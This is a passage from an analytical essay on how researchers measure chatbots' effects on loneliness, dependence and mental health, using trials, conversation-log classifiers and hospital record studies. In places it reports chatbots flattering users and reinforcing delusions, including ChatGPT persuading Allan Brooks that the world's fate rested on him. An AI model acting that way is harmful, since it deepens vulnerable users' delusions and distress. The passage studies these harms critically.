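The cause of the extra loneliness is less clear. Lost time is an unlikely explanation, because the daily chats were brief. Louis Fréget suggested to Fortune that conversations with AI might "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination", leaving people less inclined to go out. If he is right, the loneliness could come from dwelling on one's life every day, and keeping a diary might have the same effect. The trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of daily reflection, but it could have if it had included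 a third group that kept a journal, as the student trial did.

In the French trial, adding personal AI conversations made people lonelier and left them with less company. In the deactivation study, taking AI away had the opposite effects. The two studies differ in country, type of use and incentives, so a single flaw is unlikely to explain both results. Together they are probably the best evidence so far that chatbots can reduce contact between people.

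### Three weeks with Replika

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* compared the companion app Replika with word games and found no such effect. Of the 183 participants, 155 finished. With so few people, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano could easily have missed an effect of the size that the French researchers planned for.

The trial is more useful as an example of why the wording of items matters. After one week, the chatbot group reported a greater "desire to socially connect" (1.95 against 1.46 on a scale from 1 to 5), though there was no significant difference by the third week. The three items were about whether people wanted or needed someone to talk to, support, or company "right now". A lonely person would agree with all three, and none specifies that the company should be human, so the higher score doesn't show that Replika encouraged people to go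 out and make friends.

Guingrich and Graziano also asked people directly whether their daily activity had helped or harmed their relationships. Those who saw Replika as more humanlike reported more positive effects, with a correlation of 0.71 by day 21. But how humanlike they found Replika was not significantly related to their scores on an 18-item social health scale, which covers friendships, family and belonging without mentioning the chatbot. People who like a companion may credit it with improvements that a neutral questionnaire doesn't detect, so investigators shouldn't rely on users' own accounts of what the chatbot did for them.

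### A year on Character.AI

Three or four weeks may be too short for friendships to fade, and a survey taken at a single time can't show whether chatbot use caused isolation. Bükow (2025), in *Relationship between use of AI conversation tools and loneliness discovered*, describes a survey of nearly 3,300 adults in which people who regularly chatted with AI about everyday life were often lonelier and more isolated, but they may have been isolated before they started.

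Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, where people talk to fictional characters, romantic partners and other personas. They surveyed 439 of these users again about 12 months later. Each time, they measured how intensively people used the chatbots, whether people used them for companionship and how readily people confided in them. They measured wellbeing by averaging six items on life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support.

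Chatbot use at the start had no significant direct association with wellbeing a year later. After the researchers accounted for starting wellbeing and later use, the coefficients for the three kinds of use were only −0.03 or −0.04. They did find indirect associations, calculated by multiplying the coefficients along a chain. People who used chatbots more intensively at follow-up spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher wellbeing (about 0.14), giving an indirect association of −0.02. The results for companionship and confiding were almost the same.

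In Zhang and colleagues' study, reduced in-person contact accounted for only about a quarter of the association between intensity of use and lower wellbeing. The association that remained after accounting for in-person contact was −0.06, which was not significant (p = 0.07), but that doesn't make it zero. These estimates don't support the conclusion in the abstract that reduced in-person contact "mainly" explained the link between sustained use and lower wellbeing.

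It is also unclear whether chatbot use or the loss of in-person time came first. The researchers asked about in-person time only in the second survey, along with later chatbot use and wellbeing. Someone who lost touch with friends after moving house and then turned to Character.AI would show the same pattern. The measures of contact and wellbeing also overlap, since three of the six wellbeing items concern loneliness, belonging and support. The highest answer for in-person time was "more than 3 hours" a day, so a shop assistant who gave up every evening with friends could still give that answer because of time spent with people at work.

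About 63% of the original participants did not return, nearly all because they were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. Heavy users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to come back. The researchers adjusted for each person's estimated chance of returning, but they could base that estimate only on what people reported in the first survey, so it can't account for someone who left because of a crisis that began in the sixth month.

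Attrition can also make a sample's wellbeing appear to decline. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 among all 1,182 people in the first survey and 4.41 among the 439 who returned for the second. Those who returned tended to have lower wellbeing from the start.

### What dependence scales ask

Researchers usually measure dependence and related habits by asking people how much they agree with a list of statements. The intensity scale that Zhang and colleagues used measures how far chatbots have become part of daily life, which is not strictly the same as dependence. It also mixes several things that studies of dependence need to separate.

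| Item, shortened | What it captures | Average in the first survey |
|---|---|---|
| How many chatbots one can talk to about private matters | Confiding | 1.87 (0–5) |
| Time spent chatting per day | Amount of use | 2.69 (1–6) |
| Chatbots are part of everyday activity | Habit | 4.50 (1–7) |
| Proud to tell people about using them | Attitude | 4.03 (1–7) |
| Chatbots have become part of the daily routine | Habit | 4.45 (1–7) |
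| Feels out of touch after a while without them | Missing them | 3.54 (1–7) |
| Would be sorry if they were no longer available | Attachment or usefulness | 4.97 (1–7) |

People agreed most with the last item, but it is among the least informative about harm, because most people would be sorry to lose a service they use regularly, such as a commuter train line. Only the item about feeling out of touch comes close to measuring distress when people are without the chatbot, and none of the seven covers problems caused by chatting.

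Problematic-use scales are more direct. Their designers often adapt the criteria for gambling or gaming disorders, which for a chatbot might look like this:

| Criterion | Possible statement | Could a useful tool explain agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation | I think about the chatbot when I'm not using it | Yes, for someone writing a novel with it |
| Escape | I use it to get away from bad moods | Yes, if it works |
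| Withdrawal | I get upset when I can't use it | Sometimes, such as on the night before a deadline |
| Tolerance | I need longer and longer chats to feel satisfied | Probably not |
| Loss of control | I have tried to cut down and failed | No |
| Conflict | I have lost sleep, work or friends because of it | No |

Someone who agrees with the first three statements gets the same total score as someone who agrees with the last three, although the second person is in much more trouble. Investigators should therefore report loss of control and conflict separately.

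### Items that measure use twice

Some items in dependence scales are related to chatbot use by construction. If a scale averages seven equally weighted, uncorrelated items, each item will still correlate at 0.38 with the average (1 divided by the square root of 7) because the average includes it. A researcher who includes daily chatting time in a dependence score will therefore find that people who chat longer score as more dependent, even if nothing else about them differs.

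The remedy is to remove the overlapping items. *Return to Work One Year after Moderate to Severe Traumatic Injury* left out the WHODAS question about ability to work because it would have interfered with the study's outcome. Removing the question about time still leaves some overlap, since "part of my daily routine" also describes frequent use. Overlap of this kind may contribute to the link that Fang and colleagues found between longer daily use and problematic use.

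Assigning use at random also makes dependence scores harder to interpret. In the invented trial, everyone in the chatbot group who follows the investigators' instructions will have made the companion part of their daily routine, while people in the comparison group can't be upset about losing a companion they never had. A difference in dependence scores on day 28 would therefore partly reflect the instructions.

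Guingrich and Graziano avoided this problem by asking people four weeks after the trial whether they had carried on. Of the 65 people in each group who answered, 14 (22%) had continued with Replika and 40 (62%) with the word games. Six were still using Replika, and 26 were still playing. This is decent evidence that three weeks of Replika doesn't make most people dependent on it. It is weaker evidence about people who seek out a companion themselves, since researchers paid these participants to try one. Continued use is also a poor measure of dependence, because few people would say that the 26 who were still playing word games had been harmed.

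### Harm, route to harm or useful tool

Dependence can be a harm in itself. A person who wants to stop chatting and can't, or who is miserable whenever the app is down, is suffering even if their work and friendships are intact. They are also vulnerable if the company changes or withdraws the chatbot.

More often, people worry about dependence because it might lead to other harms, such as lost sleep or fewer friends. Dependence is then a surrogate outcome, and investigators should measure sleep and friendships too, because some people may be attached to a chatbot for years without losing either.

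People can also depend on a chatbot because it is useful. A blind person who uses an AI to read the post would be upset to lose it, and a scale that counted this distress as a symptom would be measuring how useful the AI is.

Asking people how much they value a chatbot isn't enough to show whether it improves their wellbeing. The French survey form asks how many euros someone would want in return for giving up AI for a week. Fréget and colleagues point out in their plan that this figure might rise even if wellbeing does not, though economists would normally take a high figure as a sign that people benefit. A heavy smoker might also want a lot of money to go a week without cigarettes.

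Researchers can learn more by taking the chatbot away and seeing what happens. If people are restless for a few days and then sleep better and see more of their friends, their dependence was probably harming them. If they fall behind at work and stay behind, they have lost something useful. In the deactivation study, mood and working time barely changed and contact with others increased, which suggests that the average participant neither suffered severe withdrawal nor lost an essential tool. However, Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most attached users.

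For the invented trial, a reasonable rule would be to count someone as harmfully dependent only if they report both loss of control and a problem with sleep, work or relationships. The questions should cover phones, games and apps in general so that both groups can answer them. Then, if the companion replaces another compulsive habit, the totals will not rise.

### Scores near the minimum

Few people report serious dependence, so most scores are close to the lowest possible value, which researchers call a *floor effect*. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the average starting score for problematic use was 1.20 on a scale whose minimum is 1.

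A floor effect makes it hard to tell a better design from a worse one. If nearly everyone gets the lowest score, 1, with an ordinary chatbot, a version that creates less attachment can't lower their scores, so the two will look alike. The scale also misses the early stages of a problem. Someone who has never opened a companion app and someone who has begun to look forward to the evening chat may both answer "never" to every question about distress and lost sleep.

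As with symptom scores, the average dependence score can hide the few people who become dependent. Suppose 95% of the comparison group score 1 and the other 5% score 3. If the chatbot moves another 1% of people from 1 to 3, the mean rises by only about 0.05 SD, half the smallest difference the invented trial can reliably detect.

Functioning scales have a similar floor, because most healthy adults report little or no difficulty. Researchers can get more information from the same number of people by recruiting those who already use a companion chatbot for hours a day and randomly assigning half of them to cut down. More of these participants will have scores that can rise or fall, although the results will apply to heavy users and not to new users.

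## Signs of distress and reliance in conversation logs

If a chatbot triggered mania in one user in a thousand, a survey of 1,500 users would probably miss it, because only one or two of them would have become ill. Chatbot companies have conversation logs from millions of people, so they can look for rare problems without a survey.

### How a conversation becomes a number

Researchers first define a category, such as "the user expresses affection for the chatbot". They put the definition into a prompt, called a *classifier*, and have a language model label conversations with it. They then compare some of the labels with human judgements and report how often the label occurs. For one of OpenAI's classifiers, the model judges whether the chatbot's latest message used a pet name such as "honey" and answers yes, no or unsure.

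The share of conversations counted depends heavily on the definition. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) put emotionally motivated conversations at 2.9% of the total. Anthropic later analyzed a million conversations and found that people asked for personal advice in about 6% of them, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?* The later category includes questions about careers and money, so the higher figure doesn't mean that emotional use doubled.

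High agreement with human raters can also be misleading. If one conversation in a thousand contains a delusion, a model that always answers "no" will agree with perfect raters 99.9% of the time. Its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be zero. Researchers should therefore report kappa, or the numbers of false positives and false negatives, as well as percentage agreement.

The last choice is whether to count conversations or messages, which can give very different rates from the same data. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, studied 114 conversations donated by users of Character.AI and Replika. They found behaviours related to emotional overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations but in only 9.8% of the users' messages.

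Long conversations also give a classifier more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of messages, and one flagged message is enough to flag a conversation, it will flag about 5% of harmless ten-message conversations and 39% of harmless hundred-message ones. The same problem occurs when researchers count flagged users, so heavy users can look more troubled just because they send more messages.

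### Emotional use of ChatGPT

Jason Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab applied 25 classifiers to over three million ChatGPT conversations for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. Five covered broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. The other twenty looked for specific behaviour by the user or the chatbot, and the researchers ran them only on conversations flagged for a related theme. This produced about 36 million labels, and no human read the conversations.

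The researchers compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with its heaviest users, whose conversations triggered every classifier more often. Even among the roughly 6,000 heavy users, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. An average rate of 3%, for example, could therefore be far from the rate of almost every individual user.

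Phang and colleagues also surveyed 4,076 users, but could compare classifier labels with survey answers for only about 400 of them. Users who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers for affection and for seeking support more often. The paper shows this as a trend and doesn't quantify how closely the labels matched the answers. The trend suggests that the classifiers detect something real, but calling ChatGPT a friend is an opinion about a product. The linked MIT trial provides more relevant evidence, because participants who reported more loneliness at the start later triggered the classifiers more often.

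The trial also shows that raw log comparisons can mislead. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 ordinary conversations, most classifiers fired three to ten times as often in voice chats as in text chats. But when the researchers assigned people to voice or text, the classifiers for the chatbot's emotional behaviour fired more often in text, even compared with the engaging voice. The difference in ordinary use probably came more from who chose voice, and what they wanted from it, than from voice itself.

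### Changes in tone within Claude conversations

Anthropic started with about 4.5 million Claude conversations from April 2025. It removed those in which people were mainly producing content, such as stories or adverts, and kept 131,484 in which they sought advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or role-play. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

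To see whether the chats made people more negative, Anthropic had a model rate the tone of users' messages from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). Anthropic left out role-play and compared each user's first three messages with their last three, in conversations with at least six user messages. The tone typically became slightly more positive, though the most common result was no change. Anthropic calls the absence of clear negative spirals "reassuring".

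A more positive tone by the end of a conversation is only mildly reassuring. As Anthropic acknowledges, people tend to open with a problem and then discuss it in more neutral language, so their tone could improve even if their mood did not. In the labelling prompt in its *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025), Anthropic also tells the model to ignore the subject and rate only the expressed feeling, and gives "I feel such peace thinking about death" as its example of a positive message. By this measure, someone who grows calm after deciding to die or who becomes manic has improved.

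A harmful spiral may also take weeks to develop, but Anthropic measured changes within single conversations. It makes no claim about lasting effects and says it did not study emotional dependency, the reinforcement of delusions, or individual users over time.

Its accuracy checks were modest. Three people labelled 100 conversations from users who had agreed to share them, and Claude's labels for the type of conversation matched theirs 84.3% of the time. Anthropic tested the tone ratings mainly on film reviews and tweets, which are not much like conversations about personal problems such as divorce.

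### Harmful patterns in real use

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for more serious problems in 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025. They had a model rate each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, or to lead the user to leave moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. The ratings were none, mild, moderate and severe, with severe including, for example, confirming a user's belief in a government plot.

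| What the model looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had taken an action at odds with their values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% |

The first row describes a risk, and the next two describe signs that something had happened, such as a user writing that they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted. Sharma and colleagues think the figures in those two rows are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never come back to say so. That is plausible, but false alarms would raise the figures.

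More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation except the severe ones. Severe conversations matter most here, so it would be more useful to know how many of them the model found and how many of its "severe" ratings humans agreed with.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that measured wellbeing by user approval might therefore favour the conversations that its safety researchers worry about.

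Another approach is to start with people who have been harmed. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Their classifiers found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages and signs of flattery or excessive agreement in more than 80% of the chatbot's. Agreement between the classifiers' labels and the researchers' (kappa 0.566) was almost as high as agreement among the researchers themselves (0.613).

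These logs show in detail what a delusional spiral looks like, but not how common such spirals are, because the researchers sought out people who reported harm and excluded logs without signs of delusion. The logs also can't show which signs are useful warnings. If chatbots flattered unharmed users in 70% of messages, flattery would be of little use for identifying people in danger.

### OpenAI's weekly rates

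In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for three kinds of sign.

| Sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit indicators of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

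Some users appear in more than one row, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. The two suicide figures are also defined differently, since only the message rate includes implicit indicators.

Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) applies the 0.15% weekly rate of suicidal signs to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, which gives about 1.2 million people. The headline leaves out the word "potential", and nobody had assessed these people. A weekly rate is also a poor guide to how many people show such signs over a year. Among people who use ChatGPT every week, the yearly figure could be as low as 0.15%, if the same people show signs every week, or as high as 7.8%, if different people do each week.

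OpenAI also reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time about whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. They weren't judging which users were ill, so the figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the rates in the table. The agreement also isn't especially high, because clinicians who each considered half of the replies undesirable would agree 50% of the time by chance.

The rates were more than a year old by December 2026. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, gives a new total of more than 900 million weekly users but no new rates, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on the 2025 figures for emotional attachment. Chakarian (2026) writes in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that OpenAI had released its first report on teenagers' use by October. Multiplying the old rates by the new number of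 users would be risky, because both the users and the chatbot have changed. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones.

Some of OpenAI's later figures measure the chatbot's replies. For instance, OpenAI reports that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant. This doesn't show whether fewer users were in distress.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

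When a problem is rare, even an accurate classifier can flag mostly people who don't have it. Two figures describe its accuracy. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases it flags, and *specificity* is the share of everyone else it doesn't flag.

Suppose that 0.1% of a million users are in a suicidal crisis, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. It will flag 900 of the 1,000 people in crisis. It will also wrongly flag 1% of the other 999,000, which is 9,990 people. Of the 10,890 flagged users, 900, or about 8%, are true cases. A company that reported the share of flagged users as the rate of suicidal crisis would put it at 1.09%, almost eleven times the true figure.

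| Specificity | True cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are true | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 1.09% |
| 99.9% | 900 | 999 | 47% | 0.19% |
| 99.99% | 900 | 100 | 90% | 0.10% |

OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, where it compares its task to testing for a rare disease, but it doesn't report sensitivity or specificity alongside its estimated rates. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.15% of users would produce a rate of 0.15% even if nobody was suicidal. That is surely not what happened, but it shows how much the estimates depend on specificity.

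If researchers know the error rates, they can correct for them:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Here the false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity. In the example, (1.09% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) gives the true rate of 0.1%. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If the researchers think this rate is 0.9% when it is really 1%, they will estimate a true rate of 0.21%, more than double the right answer. If they think it is 1.1%, they will get a negative number. To estimate the false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points, they would need to check about 38,000 people who are not in crisis.

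Having clinicians read a random sample of the flagged conversations is much cheaper. If about 8% of the flagged conversations were true cases, a sample of 500 would let the researchers estimate that share to within about 2.4 percentage points. They would still need a way to find the cases that the classifier missed. Clinicians would also have to read people's most private conversations, which is partly why companies automate the work.

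False alarms matter less if the response to a flag is harmless. Showing a helpline number to twelve people to reach one in crisis seems worthwhile, but calling the police on all twelve does not.

### When a sign can stand in for harm

Even a perfect classifier would measure only what people typed. A company that treats a fall in worrying messages as evidence of less harm is using those messages as a surrogate outcome. To justify this, it has to show both that the messages predict the harm and that reducing them reduces the harm. The first doesn't guarantee the second, because worrying messages could become less frequent while the harm stays the same.

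Nguyen and colleagues provide some evidence on whether signs of overreliance predict harm. They separated these signs, such as repeatedly seeking support or deferring to the chatbot's judgement, from visible harm. Of the 114 conversations, 72 contained at least one sign and 12 (10.5%) contained visible harm. So even if all 12 harmful conversations also contained a sign, five out of six conversations with a sign contained no visible harm. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a recurring combination of signs is more worrying than any one of them, which seems sensible.

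Their study can't establish that the signs predict harm, because they looked for both in the same transcripts. A user who lost a job but never mentioned it would count as unharmed. A better test would record the signs in one month and measure sleep, work and symptoms in the next. It would then check whether the signs predict these outcomes better than the person's starting condition does.

Only an experiment can show whether changing a sign changes the harm. In the MIT trial, people assigned to personal conversations triggered the classifiers more often, but the revised analysis found no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness or dependence. This hints that changing the signs may not change the harm, though the trial could have missed small effects, and talking about one's feelings on request may differ from doing so spontaneously.

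Signs of distress and reliance in logs could also become more or less common without a matching change in users' wellbeing. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to encourage real-world connection when users say they prefer the chatbot to people. Some users may take the advice and call a friend, while others may just stop saying such things to ChatGPT. The rate of emotional attachment in the logs would fall in both cases. People may also mention suicide less often to a cold chatbot than to a kind one, so the kinder design could look more dangerous because its users trust it.

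A company that uses a sign to decide who should see a helpline number needs to know only that the sign identifies people in trouble. If it wants to say that a new version of the chatbot is safer because fewer users trigger the classifier, it also needs evidence that making the sign less common reduces harm. The same question applies to OpenAI's estimate that its October 2025 update cut undesirable replies by 65–80%, because better replies are meant to protect users but may not have done so.

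### What logs can and can't see

Logs sometimes contain things that people tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who, before she died, confided suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. A questionnaire might well have missed these thoughts too. Logs also record what was said and when, to the minute, so researchers don't have to rely on someone's memory of when a delusion began or what the chatbot replied.

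Conversation logs can reveal a problem while it is developing. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reviewed more than a million words of the conversations in which ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks that the world's fate was in his hands. He found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages, though one case can't show how often the same tools would flag harmless conversations.

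Often nobody was looking for signs of distress in conversation logs. OpenAI's investigators at first searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, not self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. A low count of distressed users then would have reflected what the company was searching for.

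Words that suggest distress can also be misread. Nguyen and colleagues set aside 41 of their 155 transcripts because these were entirely role-play, in which a character's despair may not be the user's own. Someone asking how to help a suicidal brother may use the same words as someone who is suicidal. Phang and colleagues analysed only conversations in English, so their results may not hold for people who confide in another language.

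Conversation logs omit most of a user's life. If someone who has chatted every night suddenly stops, the company can't tell from the logs alone whether they have recovered, switched to another app or gone into hospital. This is one reason to link logs with health records where people consent.

As in the Therabot trial, the comparison group in the invented trial may have too few conversations for the investigators to compare flagged messages between the groups. They could still use a classifier to find chatbot users who need help, but they would need an equally good way to find people in trouble in the comparison group, such as a weekly question followed by a phone call to anyone whose answer is worrying. Otherwise, staff would record more crises in the chatbot group because they were looking for them there, and the extra help that group received could hide any harm the chatbot did.

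## Diagnoses, hospital admissions and deaths

Clinical events (diagnoses, emergency visits, hospital admissions, suicide attempts and deaths) carry the most weight in arguments about severe harm, mainly because they are much less ambiguous than chat messages. Somebody who types a worrying message to a chatbot may be joking, writing a novel or seriously ill. Clinical events are also serious in themselves, so investigators don't have to show that they predict anything worse, and hospitals record them even for people who have stopped answering questionnaires.

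Clinical events still depend on more than how ill people are. Two people may be equally ill, but only one is admitted to hospital because she has a sister who calls an ambulance. An event can even be a good sign. If a chatbot persuades a suicidal user to go to an emergency department, the records will show an extra emergency visit, but that visit may save the user's life.

Before counting events, investigators have to decide what qualifies as one, who will judge each case, what period to cover, and how to determine the chatbot's role.

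### What counts, and who judges it

The media often call the most alarming cases "AI psychosis". Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, usually through delusions or hallucinations. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, point out that the term is not a formal diagnosis and doesn't match any existing one. Researchers can therefore either count ordinary diagnoses of psychosis, whatever the cause, or define their own category and read people's medical notes to see who fits. In a randomised trial the ordinary diagnosis is the better choice, because comparing the groups can show whether chatbot use led to more cases without anyone having to judge the cause of each one.

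Counting only hospital admissions would miss most new cases of psychosis. In *Initiation of Antipsychotics During the First Year After First‐Episode Psychosis*, only 38.3% of the 8,052 people with a first episode were first diagnosed as inpatients.

Some events are much harder to judge than others. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 reports collected by the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe that a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them. Pairs of clinicians coded each report, with these results:

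| What the clinicians looked for | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide | 100% | 1.00 |
| Hospital admission | 89.2% | 0.74 |
| Delusions | 70.8% | 0.52 |
| First appearance of a new mental illness | 74.1% | 0.35 |
| Harm to others | 93.5% | 0.27 |

They agreed least about some of the things that a study of chatbots and psychosis most needs to know, such as whether somebody had become mentally ill for the first time. (Harm to others has high agreement but a low kappa because it was rare.)

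The findings also depended on who made the report. The clinicians found a loss of insight in 60.0% of the reports from relatives, partners and friends, but in only 22.1% of those from users. As Morrin and colleagues suggest, people in the middle of a delusion may not recognise it, and relatives may also be more likely to report severe cases. All four reports of suicide necessarily came from someone other than the user. Investigators who rely on users' own accounts will miss some of the worst outcomes, so they should ask participants at the start for permission to see their medical records and contact a relative.

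In a trial, the people who judge events shouldn't know who was in the chatbot group. An assistant could remove every mention of chatbots from the medical notes before a panel of clinicians reads them.

### The period and the chatbot's part

News reports often stress that a crisis came within a day or two of a chatbot conversation. For someone who chats every day, any crisis will come that soon after a conversation, whether or not the chatbot contributed to it.

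A short follow-up could also miss diagnoses and admissions that come later. In *The proportion of people with a first episode of psychosis*, Gannon, Teague and colleagues (2025) counted admissions within 30 days of a patient's first contact with psychiatry. That window works for people who have already reached a psychiatrist, but a trial participant who becomes delusional in the third week may not see one for months. Among the 64 reports to the Human Line Project that gave a length of chatbot use, the median was 12 months. Investigators in the invented trial should probably follow medical records for at least a year after the four weeks of chatting, although the effect will be diluted if the two groups then use chatbots in much the same way.

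Clinicians can rarely determine what part a chatbot played in an individual patient's case. In the case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors but not the primary cause. Olisaeloka and colleagues add that early symptoms may lead people to chat more, and the chatting may then make the symptoms worse. Unlike a randomised comparison, a study of existing medical records needs a judgement about the chatbot's role in each case.

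### The Vanderbilt record study

According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center noticed a rise in patients with AI-related delusions and decided to check the hospital's records. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched for AI-related keywords in the notes of people who had received mental health care between December 2022 and mid-April 2026, and kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. Two raters then read the notes, discarded incidental matches and sorted the remaining patients, 73 out of 215,712, into three groups. A third researcher settled disagreements.

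| Group | What the notes described | Patients | In a first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI psychosis | Chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Neutral | Harmless use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| AI-related psychotic content | AI as part of a delusion, without documented chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |

The raters agreed 86.1% of the time. If that figure refers to the sorting into three groups, kappa is roughly 0.79, which is good. But both raters read the same notes, so if a psychiatrist had written that ChatGPT was reinforcing a patient's delusions, they would probably both accept it, whether or not the psychiatrist was right. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that their rating system isn't clinically validated.

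The bottom row of the table shows that as many patients had delusions about AI without any documented chatbot use as had psychosis that a chatbot seemed to worsen. A delusion about ChatGPT is therefore poor evidence that ChatGPT caused it.

Bergson and colleagues also classified the chatbot's role in the 28 cases of AI psychosis. It was an amplifier in 18 cases, making existing symptoms worse by validating distorted ideas, and the object of the delusion in six. It was a catalyst, bringing on new symptoms in previously healthy people, in only three. One case fitted no category. Counting only the catalyst cases instead of all 28 lowers the rate about ninefold, from one patient in 7,700 to one in 72,000. Sixteen of the 28 had been in a psychiatric hospital before, and 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of the 17 people in a first psychotic episode had taken such medication.

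The researchers suggest that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be particularly vulnerable. They could well be right, but the way clinicians write notes could produce the same pattern. Clinicians tend to ask new patients about everything that has changed recently, while someone with long-standing schizophrenia might use ChatGPT for a year before a clinician records it. Long-term patients also have more notes, so there are more chances for one to mention harmless use, such as asking for recipes, and put them in the neutral group. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how many early-phase and long-term patients used chatbots without getting worse.

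Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model with a reputation for flattery. About 57% of the study period fell after the release, so a steady rate would have produced about 16 cases in that time. The excess could mean that GPT-4o did more harm than earlier models, but it could also reflect growth in the number of users and in clinicians' awareness. Bergson and colleagues say that their design can't establish causation.

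### The Danish record study

Aarhus University's *New research* describes a similar search by Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard in the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region. They searched 10.7 million notes on 53,974 patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten likely misspellings of each, which they got by asking ChatGPT. The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers independently read all 181 notes and discussed any disagreements.

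The researchers judged that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm from chatbot use. Delusions were the main problem in 11 of these patients, suicidality or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five. The other categories, including mania, obsessions and depression, had fewer than five each. The criteria were broader than Vanderbilt's, since a patient who asked a chatbot about suicide methods or used it to count calories obsessively could qualify. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, such as for company or to understand their symptoms, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

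Only 0.23% of the Danish patients had a note containing any of the search terms, but far more must have used a chatbot. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of people used chatbots for their mental health, although some surveyed only people who already used chatbots. If a quarter of the Danish patients had used one, only about one user in a hundred would have had such a note. The share of patients using chatbots was probably lower in the early years, but most users must still have had no such note. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports that as many as 77% of psychologists in the United States say their patients use AI.

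Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg" and thinks the rise in such notes is partly due to greater awareness among staff. Both seem likely. But staff are probably more inclined to mention a chatbot when it seems to be causing trouble, so the 38 harmed patients among the 126 don't mean that 30% of patients who use chatbots are harmed. An earlier version of the Vanderbilt paper, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, calls AI psychosis "an infrequent but real phenomenon". The notes support "real", in that clinicians are seeing such patients, but they can't support "infrequent", because nobody asked most patients about chatbots.

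Østergaard argues that we now know enough to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. This is sensible as advice to patients, since most people can cut down on ChatGPT without much difficulty and a psychotic relapse can do them great harm. But the claim about risk is stronger than the data support, because they can't show what would have happened to the same patients without a chatbot.

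### Do the hospital's figure and OpenAI's agree?

Bergson and colleagues write that their figure of 0.013% "converges with evidence provided by OpenAI", but the OpenAI estimate they refer to is more than five times as high and counts something different. OpenAI used automated searches of conversations to estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania.

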